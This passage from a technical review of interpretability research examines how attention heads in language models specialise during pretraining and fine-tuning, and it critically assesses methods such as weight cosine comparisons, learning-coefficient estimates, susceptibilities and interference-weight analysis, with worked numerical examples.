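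For each head, they calculated the covariance matrix of $M_h$, which describes how the scores for different tokens vary together. They then calculated the cosine between this matrix and the covariance matrix of $\bar{Q}$, having computed $\bar{Q}$ from 100,000 samples of web text. The cosine gives each head one number per checkpoint, its similarity to a fixed theoretical matrix.

Im and colleagues did this for layers 2, 13 and 24. The heads in layer 2 took longest to resemble the theoretical matrix. At later steps, the heads' numbers spread out more in layer 13 than in the other two layers. The researchers conclude that heads specialise faster in layer 13 and that specialisation begins in the intermediate layers.

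The spread is evidence that the heads in layer 13 differ, but it's a poor measure of how much. The method compares each head only with the theoretical matrix, and two heads can be equally similar to that matrix without being similar to each other. For example, if the matrices had only two entries and the theoretical one were (1, 0), heads at (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) would both have a cosine of 0.6 with it. Their spread would be zero, but their cosine with each other would be −0.28. Heads at (0.9, 0.44) and (0.6, 0.8) would have a spread of 0.3, but their cosine with each other would be 0.89. A large spread may only mean that some heads have moved further than others in the same direction.

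The covariance matrix also does not preserve the sign of $M_h$, because $M_h$ and $-M_h$ have the same covariance matrix. It would therefore not distinguish a head that attends to related tokens from one that avoids them. Pythia also uses RoPE on part of each head, so the QK matrix describes those coordinates only at distance zero. Comparing the $M_h$ matrices of different heads directly would fix the first two problems.

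Im and colleagues also did not test what the heads in layer 13 do. They found differentiation in three layers of one model, and calling it specialisation goes beyond the evidence. Caution is warranted because their deletion experiment showed that a clear structure in a QK matrix may have almost no effect on the loss.

### Following roles through training

Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, tracked what heads do as OLMo-7B, a model with 1,024 heads, learned facts such as the capital of Canada. They used checkpoints from every 5,000 steps up to step 200,000, plus the final model from step 651,581. For each token in a factual sentence, they traced the prediction backwards through the model and kept only the components whose contribution passed a threshold, which together form the token's circuit.

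A head's role depends on how often it appears in these circuits. General heads appear, on average, in more than 10% of the circuits for all tokens. Entity heads exceed 10% only for the tokens of the subject and answer. Relation-answer heads exceed it for the answers to one type of question, and answer-specific heads only for the answer to a single fact. A head that qualifies for more than one role is assigned the broadest one.

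The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 during training, and the number of answer-specific heads rose from 11 to 99. General heads stayed fairly consistent, but answer-specific heads changed constantly. The answer-specific heads in the final model and those in the checkpoint before it had an overlap of only 0.2 (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either). If both sets had 99 heads, they would share 33, while random sets of that size would share about 10.

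Hakimi and colleagues present this as turnover between neighbouring checkpoints. However, the last checkpoint they list before the final model is step 200,000, and about 70% of training took place after it, so the heads had plenty of time to change.

The labels could also change even if the weights barely change. If an answer has fewer than ten tokens, a head's average for that fact is either zero or above 10%, so appearing in a single circuit is enough to make a head answer-specific. Appearing in a second can remove that label. For example, Hakimi and colleagues had 14 questions about which country a city is in. With one-token answers, a head that appears in the circuit for one of these questions scores 7% on the relation and counts as answer-specific. If it appears in two, it scores 14% and counts as a relation-answer head.

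General heads get their label from an average over all the tokens in 160 sentences, which may account for some of their stability. A head's contribution is also measured relative to those of other components, so it can fall below the threshold because another component's contribution has grown. Labels of this kind can change even when the weights are identical, as they did in Nam and colleagues' gating experiments.

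We therefore can't infer from the overlap of 0.2 how far the heads' weights moved. Hakimi and colleagues report that other reasonable thresholds gave the same overall trends, but they didn't measure the weights or label the heads of one checkpoint twice with different facts. Labelling them twice would show how much the labels change when the weights are the same. One could then check whether the QK and OV matrices changed more in heads that switched roles than in heads that kept their roles.

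Continuous scores avoid the problem of thresholds. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) tracked individual heads during training using an induction score and a function-vector score, which measures how much a head's output conveys the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores started as induction heads. Their induction scores declined gradually as their function-vector scores rose, and no head showed the reverse. Noise around a threshold wouldn't produce such a consistent pattern, so some heads probably do change function.

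*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) instead selected one head in the finished model and traced it back through earlier checkpoints. In a model with 160 million parameters, the share of the head's attention on the second mention of a repeated item rose from 0.9% at step 2,000 to 85% at step 3,000. The jump can't come from switching to a different head, because the researchers tracked the same one throughout. But this approach misses heads that specialised in this way earlier in training and stopped before the end.

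### Weights and attention patterns in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, usually for one task. Heads are easy to compare before and after fine-tuning, but many cited studies of how they change compared attention patterns rather than weights.

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues' *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) is often cited on how heads' weights change during training. They fine-tuned BERT on seven language tasks and used cosine similarity to compare each head's attention patterns, averaged over up to 1,000 examples per task, before and after. They called these patterns "attention weights". The last two layers changed most on every task except detecting duplicate questions. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) repeated the comparison, also using attention patterns, and got the same result. But *The heads hypothesis*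 (2021) cites Kovaleva and colleagues as showing that "the weights in the final layers change a lot", which readers could easily take to mean the parameters.

Fine-tuning can change a late head's attention pattern even if the head's own matrices stay the same, because the pattern depends on every layer before it. Small changes in ten earlier layers can add up to a large change in the vectors that reach layer 11. Putting a head's original matrices back into the fine-tuned model would show how much of the change in its pattern comes from the head's own weights.

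*DeformAr* (2025) fine-tuned models to find names of people, places and organisations in Arabic and English text, then computed the cosine similarity between each head's query, key and value weights before and after fine-tuning. Most similarities were high. As the paper acknowledges, this comparison shows which heads fine-tuning updated but not how their attention changed.

A change to a head's weights can be important even when the cosine between the old and new matrices is high. If an OV matrix has 64 equal singular values and one of its components is removed entirely, the cosine is still $\sqrt{63/64}$, or about 0.992. In one of GPT-2 small's S-inhibition heads, the lost component could be the one that carries the signal to the name-mover heads.

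### Do the most changed heads matter most?

The best available evidence suggests that the heads that change most during fine-tuning often aren't the ones that matter most to the output, though it concerns attention patterns in whole layers. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 2 7B, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They measured how much each head's attention pattern changed and averaged the results by layer. They also used prompts with the key information masked out to estimate how much the fine-tuned model's output depended on each connection. Replacing the top-ranked connections with their values from the masked prompts hurt performance much more than replacing random ones, so the ranking picked out connections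 that matter.

The layers whose attention changed most weren't the ones with the most important components, and change and importance were largely uncorrelated across layers. This doesn't show whether the same is true of individual heads, because a layer's average can hide one head that changed a lot, and the important components included MLPs as well as heads.

Fine-tuning may often use heads that already do something relevant. *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task* (2024) compared a fine-tuned language model with a model trained on the same task from scratch. Ablating heads in later layers, such as L8H3 and L11H8, hurt the fine-tuned model most. These heads' attention patterns didn't look specific to the task, and the researchers suggest that the heads had largely developed during pretraining. In the model trained from scratch, only ablations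 in the first layer had a drastic effect.

How much a head changes is more closely linked to its importance when training can adjust only the heads' strengths. *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting* (2026) adapts a model to text classification by learning one number per head. L15H14 and L15H3 received large positive values on every dataset, while most of the adjusted heads changed for only one dataset. L14H11, for instance, attended only to the word "Phishing". In full fine-tuning, however, a head can be very important without changing, and it can change because its gradients were large or because it had to adjust to changes in earlier layers.

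None of these studies measured changes in heads' QK and OV matrices and then ablated the same heads. That experiment is needed to answer the question for individual heads, and it would take fairly little compute.

### A model with known features

Nobody has a complete list of the features that heads in a real language model could specialise in. Sagitova and colleagues therefore study an artificial task in which the right features are known. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (*Attention Head Specialization*, 2026) use the same setup to find out how much data it takes for heads to specialise.

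The input is a sequence of L tokens, each a vector of D random numbers. One token, at a random position, also contains a signal, and the model has to output that token. The signal is a combination of hidden features $k_1^*, k_2^*, \ldots$ that stay the same across sequences, while the weight $\theta_f$ of each feature can vary:

$$\hat{k} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}} \sum_f \theta_f k_f^*$$

Each head $h$ has a single trainable vector $k_h$. The head scores each token $x_\ell$ by $k_h^T x_\ell / \sqrt{D}$, applies softmax to the scores and averages the tokens using the resulting weights. The model's output is the mean over its $H$ heads. Each head corresponds to an attention head with a fixed query, whose QK matrix therefore has rank one, and an identity OV matrix. Because the query is fixed, a head has no arbitrary internal coordinates, so one can compare the vectors $k_h$ directly.

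Two sets of numbers describe the state of the model. The head-to-feature overlap measures how well a head has aligned with a feature, and the head-to-head overlap measures how similar two heads are:

$$m_{hf} = \frac{k_h^T k_f^*}{D}, \qquad q_{hh'} = \frac{k_h^T k_{h'}}{D}$$

Suppose there are two features, one with a constant weight of 1 and one whose weight is randomly 2 or −2. A head that has learned only the constant feature, with overlaps of (1, 0), gives the right token an average score of 1. Two heads with overlaps of (1, 2) and (1, −2) do better together. When the second feature's weight is 2, they give the right token scores of 5 and −3, and when it is −2, the scores swap. The other tokens' scores average zero, so one head always attends strongly to the right token, while the other attends little to it and adds noise.

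### Specialising one feature at a time

In the version studied by Sagitova and colleagues, every training step uses fresh data. All the heads first move together towards the average signal, which in the example is the constant feature. Identical heads would get identical gradients and could never separate, so what separates them is the small difference in their random starting values. If a typical starting overlap is $\eta/\sqrt{D}$ (η now stands for the size of the initial weights), the overlap with a feature grows roughly as

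$$m(\tau) \approx \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{D}}\, e^{C\tau}$$

where τ is training time and C measures how steeply the loss falls in that direction. The overlap becomes noticeable after a time of about

$$\tau \approx \frac{1}{C} \log \frac{\sqrt{D}}{\eta}$$

The loss therefore plateaus and then drops suddenly, although the growth that causes the drop is smooth. In a simulation with D = 10,000, the heads began to learn the constant feature at about τ = 1 and to separate at about τ = 10.

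When several features vary, the heads learn the one with the largest variance first, then the next largest. With ordinary softmax, different heads learn different combinations of signs, such as "feature 1 plus feature 2" and "feature 1 minus feature 2", rather than dividing the features among themselves. With F features there are $2^F$ such combinations. A head can therefore specialise without corresponding to any one feature. The account of the later stages rests partly on heuristic arguments and numerical solutions.

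Catteau and colleagues instead fix a dataset of N sequences and study the weights that minimise the training loss plus a penalty on large weights. Which features the heads recover depends on the ratio α = N/D. They recover the strongest feature once α passes a critical value, and weaker features at higher critical values. At each transition, the overlap grows continuously from zero and the error curve has a kink.

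The two kinds of transition are related because the same number, C, sets both how long specialisation takes and how much data it needs. When the penalty strength λ is large, aligning with a feature lowers the total loss only if the fall in training loss, proportional to αC, exceeds the increase in the penalty, proportional to λ. The threshold is α = λ/C. The main calculation uses a method from statistical physics that researchers haven't proved valid for this type of problem, but simulations matched its results.

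### Dataset size in BERT-Small

Catteau and colleagues looked for the same effect in language by training 32-head BERT models from scratch on fixed datasets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences, using five random seeds. For each model, they found the head whose attention best matched the grammar of 1,000 newspaper sentences and measured how often its strongest attention linked a word to its grammatical parent. This score rose sharply over a narrow range of dataset sizes, along with abrupt changes in the learning curves.

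That is good evidence that syntactic heads need a minimum amount of data under this training procedure. The minimum also depends on the learning rate, and the result doesn't establish a phase transition in the strict sense, which requires an infinitely large system. The four most common grammatical relations appeared at about the same dataset size, without the staggered sequence seen in the artificial task. The scores come from attention patterns, so the experiment doesn't show what happened to the heads' weight matrices.

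### Heads that differ only by fitting noise

The artificial task also has a phase in which the heads move apart without specialising. With two heads, one constant feature and one that changes sign, Catteau and colleagues find these phases:

| Phase | Overlap with constant feature | Overlap with sign-changing feature | Distance between heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | same for both heads | zero | zero |
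| Differentiated but unspecialised | same for both heads | zero | above zero |
| Specialised | same for both heads | opposite for the two heads | above zero |

The unspecialised but differentiated phase occurs if the penalty on large weights is weak and there is too little data to recover the sign-changing feature. The two heads then differ only in directions unrelated to either feature. They have fitted chance patterns in the training set, which lowers the training error but doesn't help them use the sign-changing feature on new data. Catteau and colleagues warn that their mathematical assumptions need particular scrutiny when the penalty is weak, although this phase did appear in simulations.

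Diverging weights don't prove that heads have specialised. The distance between the heads, which one can compute from the weights alone, is above zero in both the differentiated and the specialised phase. Only the heads' overlap with the true feature distinguishes the two phases, and in a real model that feature is unknown. Comparing attention patterns on the training data wouldn't distinguish the phases either, because heads that have fitted different noise also attend differently.

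Large language models train on much of their text only once, so they are less likely to fit noise of this kind. They are more likely to do so when fine-tuned on a few thousand examples. Training again on a fresh sample of the same kind of data could help show whether heads have specialised or fitted noise. In the artificial task, specialised heads would differ along the same feature in both runs, while heads that had fitted noise would differ in unrelated directions. In a real model, researchers would first have to align the residual streams of the two runs and match up their heads.

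## How tightly the loss constrains a head's weights

The distance between two heads' matrices can't distinguish specialisation from fitted noise. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, who traced the curves of heads in a two-layer model, instead use the refined local learning coefficient (rLLC), which measures how far one head's weights can move before the model gets worse. They hold every other weight fixed, perturb the head's own weights and record how much the loss rises. When fewer directions of change are harmless, reproducing what the head contributes takes a more detailed description of its weights, and the head counts as more complex. The rLLC isn't a weights-only method, because the loss has to be calculated on some text.

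### A shrinking volume

The definition comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Take all settings of the head's weights, near the trained ones, that keep the loss within t of its trained value. They fill some volume. When t is halved, the volume shrinks, and the coefficient is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which it shrinks as t approaches zero:

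$$\lambda = -\lim_{t \to 0} \log_2 \frac{\mathrm{vol}(t/2)}{\mathrm{vol}(t)}$$

This is the number of extra bits needed to specify weights whose loss is twice as close to the trained value.

Suppose a head has a single weight w, trained to 0, and the loss rises as $w^2$. The loss stays below t while w is between $-\sqrt{t}$ and $\sqrt{t}$, a range of width $2\sqrt{t}$. Halving t divides this width by $2^{1/2}$, so the coefficient is 1/2. If the loss rises as $w^4$ instead, the width is $2t^{1/4}$, halving t divides it by $2^{1/4}$, and the coefficient is 1/4. For t = 0.0001, the weight can move by 0.01 either way in the first case and by 0.1 in the second. A weight with no effect on the loss contributes 0. A loss of $100w^2$ still gives 1/2, because steepness changes the width but not the factor by which it shrinks when t is halved.

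With two weights, a loss of $u^2 + v^2$ has a coefficient of 1. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the contrasting example of $(u+v)^2$, whose coefficient is only 1/2 because raising $u$ and lowering $v$ by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. For the same reason, reparameterisation symmetries, such as doubling a head's queries and halving its keys, add nothing to the coefficient.

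### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

The model has a residual stream of 256 dimensions and 8 heads per layer, so a head of the usual size has 32,768 weights, too many to measure the volume directly. Wang and colleagues instead draw random weights near the trained ones and average the loss. Write v for the head's weights, v* for their trained values and $\ell_n(v)$ for the loss on n text sequences with the rest of the model fixed. The estimate is

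$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta \left( \mathbb{E}[\ell_n(v)] - \ell_n(v^*) \right)$$

where the average is over draws with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left( -n\beta\, \ell_n(v) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2} \|v - v^*\|^2 \right)$$

A larger nβ makes draws with a high loss rarer, and a larger γ keeps the draws closer to v*. Leaving out the γ term shows why this works. For a loss of $w^2$, the average of $n\beta w^2$ over the draws is then exactly 1/2, and for $w^4$ the average of $n\beta w^4$ is exactly 1/4, whatever the value of nβ.

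The draws come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise:

1. Start at the trained weights and record the loss.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss on a small batch of text, for this head's weights only.
3. Change the weights by $-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\left[n\beta \nabla \ell(v) + \gamma (v - v^*)\right] + \sqrt{\epsilon}\, \xi$. The gradient term lowers the loss, the γ term pulls the weights back towards v*, and ξ is random noise.
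4. Record the new loss and go back to step 2, for 200 draws.
5. Do this in four independent chains, average the recorded losses, subtract the starting loss and multiply by nβ.

Wang and colleagues used a step size ε of 0.001, with nβ = 30 and γ = 200. If the average loss were 0.5 above the starting loss, the estimate would be 30 × 0.5 = 15.

The pull towards v* affects the result. For a loss that is exactly quadratic, with curvatures $\mu_i$ in its different directions, a formula that Ji and colleagues use gives

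$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i \frac{n\beta\, \mu_i}{n\beta\, \mu_i + \gamma}$$

The loss $w^2$ has curvature 2, so even perfect sampling with these settings would give 0.12 instead of 0.5. The estimate is a soft count of the directions in which the loss constrains the weights more strongly than the pull does.

The absolute values of the estimates are also hard to trust because nobody knows a transformer's true coefficient to check them against. The estimator also assumes that the trained weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely partway through training. Wang and colleagues therefore rely only on the order of the estimates, and they justify this by experience rather than proof. *From Global to Local* (2025) tested samplers on deep linear networks, which are stacks of matrices simple enough that the true coefficient can be calculated. Samplers that adapt their step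 size to each weight did better than plain SGLD.

### Sorting heads by their curves

In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues tracked all 16 heads of an attention-only transformer with 3 million parameters through 50,000 training steps. To label the heads independently, they replaced each head's output with its mean, collected the 1,000 tokens whose predictions worsened most, and looked for patterns in them. They also used attention scores and inspected examples by hand. They found two previous-token heads, one head that attends to the current token, two induction heads and eleven "multigram" heads, which have memorised common token sequences, some with gaps, such as "prevent … from".

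As the heads' rLLC curves diverged, they formed groups that largely matched these types. In layer 1, four clustering algorithms all separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. With more clusters, the two heads that specialise in closing brackets and similar paired constructions formed their own group. The match was weaker in layer 0, where the algorithms, when set to produce two clusters, grouped the multigram head L0H0 with the previous-token and current-token heads. L0H0 had attended to spaces for part of training, so its curve may reflect a role it no longer has.

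The match is encouraging, but there were only eight curves per layer. Wang and colleagues chose the number of clusters by eye because the usual quality measures didn't help, and they clustered the general-text and code curves together. They also say they couldn't have clustered the heads confidently from the final values alone, so the method needs checkpoints as well as data.

In layer 1, induction and bracket-matching heads ended with low values, while heads that had memorised more sequences had higher ones. This fits the idea of description length, since the rule "find the last occurrence of this token and copy what followed" is shorter than a list of phrases. But the count of memorised sequences covers only those among the 1,000 most affected tokens, so it is a rough measure of what a head stores. A low value also doesn't show what a head does, because many different rules are short.

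### What changing the data adds

Wang and colleagues got a more specific result by replacing general text with code, both for sampling and for measuring the loss. They predicted that the induction heads' values would rise, because code repeats itself a lot, and that the multigram heads' values would fall. Both happened, and L1H6 had a clearly higher value on code than the other induction head.

The code curves also showed that L1H7 developed several thousand steps before L1H6. An ablation test supported this order. The researchers scored how much the model benefits from extra context by taking the difference between its loss on the 500th token of a text and on the 50th. When they ablated one induction head, this score improved as the other developed.

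They next used text probabilities from a one-layer transformer as the data, which restricts the measurement to sequences that a single layer can predict. With this data, the values for layer 0's multigram heads fell late in training, which suggested that the heads were shifting from predicting simple sequences to supporting layer 1. For example, L0H0 helped predict "ago" after "years" early in training, but by the end L1H0 did this instead. Path patching, which changes a head's output only along its route to one other head, supported this interpretation for nested brackets by showing that the bracket head L1H5 came to depend on the layer 0 multigram heads. The Composition Scores between the two groups also rose together at about that time.

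### Curvature, ablation and other seeds

An alternative that takes less compute is the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The trace sums the curvatures in all directions. It treats a weight that contributes $w^4$ to the loss like a weight with no effect, because both have zero curvature at w = 0, but it counts $100w^2$ a hundred times as much as $w^2$. In the two-layer model, the trace separated some head types, though its curves were noisier and L1H6 looked much like a multigram head. On code, it was hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues also tried the Hessian's rank, half of which is a lower bound on the learning coefficient, but only for the whole model, and they couldn't estimate it reliably. Their claim that the learning coefficient "consistently outperforms" these measures is therefore too strong for the rank.

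Ablation showed more clearly than the rLLC that L0H0 was unusual during training, while the rLLC was better at distinguishing L1H6 and the current-token head. At the end of training, replacing each head's output with its output on a different, randomly chosen text ranked the heads in nearly the same order as the rLLC. For a finished model, this simpler test may give much of the same information with less computation.

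Three more training runs from different random starts gave similar curves, although two of the four runs had only one induction head and one previous-token head. Clusters fitted to the first run sorted most heads in the other runs correctly. In one run they misclassified a previous-token head as a current-token head, and in another they did not identify the current-token head. This is better evidence than the original clustering, because the researchers fixed the clusters before applying them to the new runs.

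### Susceptibilities

The comparison with code led to a finer measurement. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, define a head's susceptibility as its response to a small shift in the data, which can be as narrow as giving extra weight to one token y after one context x:

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\left( \phi_C,\ \ell_{xy} - L \right)$$

Here L is the loss on all the data, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that one token, and $\phi_C$ is the rise in L when only head C's weights vary. The covariance is over weights sampled near the trained ones. The rLLC estimates the average of $\phi_C$, so a susceptibility is roughly the rate at which a head's rLLC changes as the data change.

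Unlike the rLLC, it has a sign. After subtracting each head's average, a negative value means that perturbations of the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make y less likely. Baker and colleagues interpret a negative value as the head helping to predict y, and a positive value as the head suppressing y. This isn't necessarily suppression in the sense used for L10H7 in GPT-2 small. A preliminary comparison with neurons that directly raise or lower logits found no simple relation.

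Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for the same two-layer model, using 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation. The first component affected all heads alike and accounted for 95% of the variance in layer 0 and 99% in layer 1. It mostly distinguished the starts of words from their ends. The second component had positive values for the five heads that Wang and colleagues placed in the induction circuit and negative values for the rest. This component separated induction heads from multigram heads in all four training runs.

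That consistency matters because the second component accounted for only 1.8% of the variance in layer 0 and 0.4% in layer 1. But the researchers already knew the circuit, and someone who didn't might not have seen why such a small component was important. The third component was related to brackets, but less clearly.

Later work mostly used susceptibilities to study the data a model responds to, rather than to label its heads. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped them through training and found similar maps for four random seeds. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) calculated them for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M and found 510 interpretable clusters, such as sentence openings and exponents in formulas. Half of the clusters matched features that a separate method, sparse autoencoders, had found in Pythia-70M. The clusters remained coherent in models with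 up to 1.4 billion parameters. This suggests the measurements pick up real patterns in larger models, but a cluster of tokens doesn't show what any one head does.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies susceptibilities to reward models, which score other models' answers, and gives sampling settings for one with 9 billion parameters. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) estimates the learning coefficient of whole transformers, not of single heads. Measuring heads separately takes a lot of computation because each one needs its own set of samples.

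### A test in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues checked the method against an independently identified mechanism in a larger model. They used ablations and other interventions to find 26 components that help Pythia-1B close brackets. They then estimated how tightly the loss constrains each of the model's 128 heads and 16 MLPs.

Plain SGLD failed. With the standard settings of a public implementation, the typical weight moved about three times its usual size from its trained value, and none of the 48 chains stayed where the model's predictions were roughly unchanged. At the smaller of two step sizes, the estimate was negative in at least 21 of 24 cases, though a true coefficient cannot be negative. The sampler had found weights with a lower loss than the trained ones, so the assumption that the trained weights were at a local minimum was false. A pull towards the trained weights strong enough to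 keep the sampler close overwhelmed the loss gradient. Gordon and colleagues used a sampler with adaptive step sizes, so their results need not have this problem, but anyone using the method on a large model should check how far the weights move.

To avoid the problem, Ji and colleagues measured the change from the model's own predictions instead of the ordinary loss, which makes the trained weights an exact minimum. They also checked that the samples stayed close to the trained weights. On the bracket task, the resulting estimates had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the effect of ablating each component, and 0.51 among heads alone. On brackets in natural text, the correlations were 0.16 and −0.18. The bracket-task result supports a link between constraint and importance, but the link did not hold for heads in natural text.

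The estimates also depended on the choice of coordinates, although the true coefficient does not. Sampling all weights with the same absolute spread, rather than a spread relative to their usual size, raised the overall correlations to 0.86 and 0.56.

The estimates also measured almost nothing beyond curvature. Their ranking of the components had a correlation of 0.997 with the ranking by Fisher trace, which equals the Hessian trace for this loss. In a separate calculation, which extended to settings where the estimate is closer to a count of constrained directions, the correction for higher-order terms such as $w^4$ was typically about 0.03% of the estimate. If the rLLC was clearer than the Hessian trace in the two-layer model, this may be because it caps each direction's contribution, or because its samples moved further away, rather than because it detected higher-order structure.

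Single-head estimates were a poor guide to redundancy. The eight heads in layer 0 could largely compensate for one another, so ablating them all together did far more damage than the sum of the separate ablations. But the estimate for the group was 5.8% below the sum of the single-head estimates.

Across 154 checkpoints, changes in a component's Fisher trace had a median partial correlation of 0.51 with changes in its ablation effect. The correlation was 0.50 with the median ablation effect of all components, so most of this was a trend shared by the whole model. Soft counts of constrained directions were more specific to each component, with correlations of 0.40 for its own ablation effect and 0.13 for the median. But for the 26 bracket components, the correlation with their own effects was only 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that these components grew stronger along directions that the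 loss already constrained, which a count doesn't measure.

They didn't cluster heads by the shapes of their curves, so their results don't test the match with head types in the two-layer model. To find out what makes a component's Fisher trace change, they combined weights from neighbouring checkpoints for 33 components. The component's own weights accounted for 21% of the change, earlier layers for 35%, and the remaining weights, mostly in later layers, for 44%. A head can therefore become more or less tightly constrained even if none of its own weights change.

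## What the weights leave out

A head's function depends on both its weights and the vectors it receives from earlier layers. Two models can therefore contain the same head even though it is useful in only one of them.

### The same head in two models

Take a residual stream with four coordinates that stand for "noun", "adverb", "plural noun" and "plural verb comes next". The unembedding adds the fourth coordinate to the logits of verb forms such as "bark". Two models, A and B, both have this head in their second layer, with d_head = 1:

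- $W_Q$ = (0, 1.39, 0, 0)
- $W_K$ = (1, 0, 0, 0)
- $W_V$ = (0, 0, 1, 0)
- $W_O$ = (0, 0, 0, 5), written as a column

When both models run on "Dogs often", the scores at "often" are 1.39 for "Dogs" and 0 for "often" itself. Their exponentials are about 4 and 1, so the head gives 0.8 of its attention to "Dogs".

In model A, the first layer's MLP writes a 1 to the third coordinate at every plural noun. "Dogs" reaches the head as (1, 0, 1, 0), its value is 1, and the head raises the logit of "bark" by 0.8 × 5 = 4. In model B, no earlier layer writes to the third coordinate, so "dogs" reaches the head as (1, 0, 0, 0) and its value is 0. The head writes nothing on this or any other text.

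Every measure that uses only the head's own matrices gives the same result for both models, and even the attention pattern is the same. Vocabulary projection gives zero for both because the token embeddings are zero in the third coordinate, so it is right about model B and wrong about model A. Passing the embeddings through the first MLP corrects the error for "Dogs", but it wouldn't work for "sheep", which is plural in "these sheep often" and singular in "this sheep often".

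Training makes a case as extreme as model B unlikely. The gradient for an entry of $W_V$ is proportional to the input coordinate that the entry multiplies. If that coordinate is always zero, the gradient is also zero, and weight decay shrinks the entry. Large, well-matched weights are therefore indirect evidence that the head once received suitable input, but it may no longer do so, since earlier layers can change late in training or during fine-tuning.

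Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, give a formal version of the argument. They studied small transformers that learn to close nested brackets of several types. In a two-layer model whose first layer outputs only each bracket's type and depth, perfect prediction at every length requires, under mild conditions,

$$(x - x')^T\, W_{QK}\, (o - c) = 0$$

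Here o and c are the vectors for an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket, and x and x′ are the vectors for any two closing brackets. The head's preference between o and c has to be the same at every closing bracket, so that a completed pair can cancel out. This condition depends on both the QK matrix and the incoming vectors, so nobody can check it from the matrix alone unless the matrix is zero, in which case the condition always holds.

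Wen and colleagues also prove that inspecting any single weight matrix can fail to distinguish two transformers that compute different functions. They start with a large random transformer and delete individual weights until it approximates either of two chosen smaller ones. The two pruned transformers can share any given matrix, because that matrix can sit in a layer that passes its input through almost unchanged. This is an existence proof about pruned random networks, so it doesn't show that the same is true of trained models. The proof also covers only one matrix at a time, whereas vocabulary projection combines a head's matrices with the embedding and unembedding.

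### MLPs and layer normalisation

Suppose that an earlier head in model A copies "these" to the position of "sheep", and the MLP then writes to the "plural noun" coordinate. The later head depends on the earlier one, but the Composition Score between the earlier head's output and the later head's values is zero because the earlier head doesn't write to that coordinate itself. The Projection Kernel also ignores MLPs, which Yamagiwa and colleagues list as a limitation.

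Layer normalisation makes a head's output depend on parts of the residual stream that the head doesn't read. Suppose another component writes a large vector at "often", in directions the head doesn't read, and this doubles the standard deviation of the residual stream there. Normalisation then halves the query, so the score for "Dogs" falls from 1.39 to 0.69 and the attention from 0.8 to 0.67. As a result, the head adds 3.3 to the logit instead of 4. Folding the learned gain into the weights doesn't remove this effect, because the standard deviation changes with the text.

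### Interference weights

Some large entries in a table of weights between features or tokens may have no useful function. Researchers at Anthropic call these interference weights. They arise because a model has many more features than dimensions, so it can't set every connection independently. In GPT-2 small, the vocabulary projection of one OV matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, but the OV matrix itself has only about 94,000 degrees of freedom, so a change that strengthens one useful connection will also change many others.

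Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, demonstrate this with a network that squeezes 100 features into 20 numbers and then tries to recover them:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Ideally, $W^T W$ would be the identity matrix, connecting each feature only to itself. But the product has rank at most 20, and the identity matrix has rank 100, so some unwanted connections must remain.

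Olah and colleagues then trained a second network from a different random start. The real connections were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Agreement between training runs might therefore help identify real connections. But interference became more structured in networks trained for longer, so agreement isn't a complete test. The researchers describe the work as very preliminary.

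Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found the same problem in a one-layer transformer trained on English text and code. They multiplied its matrices out into tables that connect tokens, positions, MLP features and logits, then measured each entry in two ways. An entry's effectiveness is an estimate of how much removing it would change the model's predictions, and its helpfulness is how much the loss rises without it.

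One table shows how the current token directly affects the logit of each possible next token. For "IN", the largest entry is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that entry affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. It has little effect because other parts of the model outweigh it, and its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the most effective entries for "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size puts "E", the token that completes "ACETYLCHOLINE", in second place.

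That path doesn't go through an attention head, but the tables for QK and OV matrices had the same general problem. Removing the least effective 70% of entries across all the tables raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, much less than removing the smallest 70% did. Size isn't always misleading, though, since the largest weights of an MLP feature for Chinese text were among its most helpful. About 48% of sampled entries helped on average, so filtering out interference still leaves far too many entries to read.

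A single large entry in a head's vocabulary projection is weak evidence of a function, because it may result from interference. A relation score is more robust, because interference is unlikely to produce the right capital for many countries. QK matrices also have the problem that two tokens with a high score may never occur in the same text.

### Several jobs in one head, one job in several heads

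Comparing heads one at a time assumes that the head is the right unit. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* tests an alternative on a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces that can span all the heads in a layer. The pieces are trained on text so that only a few should be necessary for any given input, and removing any of the others, even ones chosen by an adversary, should barely change the model's behavior.

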